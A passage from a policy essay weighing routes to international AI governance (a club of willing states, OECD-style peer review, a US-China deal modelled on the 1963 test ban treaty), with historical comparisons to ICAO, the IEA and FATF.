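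Treaties also take time. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, it entered into force in April 1947, and ICAO adopted its first standards in 1948. The essay in IPS Journal argues that governments can move much faster when they start from what a new body must do. It cites the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the anti-money-laundering body FATF, founded in 1989.

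The dates support this argument. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, and the importers set up the energy agency in November 1974. FATF issued its 40 recommendations in April 1990, nine months after its founding. It needed no treaty and began with 16 members, including the governments that oversaw the largest financial centres. ICAO started sooner than the date of its treaty suggests, because a provisional organisation began work in 1945. An AI body could likewise start with a few countries and a temporary mandate.

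But FATF started quickly because the most important governments wanted it. An AI body would not have to wait for a treaty either, though FATF's speed is no evidence that it could do without the United States.

### A club of willing states

A club can start with the governments that already agree. The Paris Call is an early example, and Burnham's compact may begin as another. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico report, cites a person familiar with the British discussions who wanted something like a coalition of the willing. A G20 agreement would still need American and Chinese approval, so the UK was likely to begin with private talks and avoid a big announcement in Miami.

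The UK is a plausible broker because its institute is experienced and well funded. However, it relies on American developers for early access to models, and Washington interrupted that access in September. This dependence will make it hard for the UK to press the American side for concessions.

A club without the United States can still include American companies, as the Paris Call does. OpenAI or Anthropic could give a group of foreign institutes the same test results and warnings, and large customers could require them to. The White House could object, as it did to early testing by the UK institute, but it would have less reason to object to shared incident reports than to foreign access to an unreleased model.

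The US government does join groups that serve its own aims. Anews reports that the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American initiative called Pax Silica, is meant to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. The signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Unlike the Paris signatories, this group has influence over supply chains, so it could make access to chips conditional on good safety oversight. But China would see the group, and probably its safety rules, as a way to contain China.

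The IPS Journal essay suggests a useful way for a club of states to reach decisions, based on the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. The convention's members assess one another and approve each assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block a critical report. Members can also use different laws if the results are comparable. The essay warns that AI has no equivalent of the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors with similar duties meet. AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates to form such a body, but few of them have any power over companies, so their governments would also have to send regulators.

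### An agreement between the United States and China

Alan Tan favours this route, with a wider treaty to follow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty on nuclear weapons is a precedent. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it in less than two weeks in July 1963. More than 100 other countries later joined, but France and China refused and continued testing in the atmosphere.

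Washington and Beijing are at least talking, and Bessent says their new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their leaders had met three times in 2026 by the end of November and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami. But AI is a difficult subject for them, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected them to make progress on farm trade first, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

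An agreement between the two powers would cover most of the companies that matter. Neither a UN agency without the United States nor a club of middle powers could do that. But the two powers would write the agreement to suit their own interests. For example, they might agree not to let AI launch weapons but not address an AI agent that damages a hospital in Kenya. Countries that joined later would have little chance to change the terms.

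The most practical course is to begin with a club that includes willing developers and works on the AI equivalents of aviation weather reports, such as a common incident form, comparable tests and urgent warnings. The United States and China could use these without joining, while addressing military AI in their own dialogue. Once the rules had worked in practice, a UN agency would be worth creating to extend them to countries outside the club. The club would fail at the harder task of restraining a race between the two powers, and its members should not let an agreement on incident forms reduce the pressure on Washington and Beijing to discuss that race.
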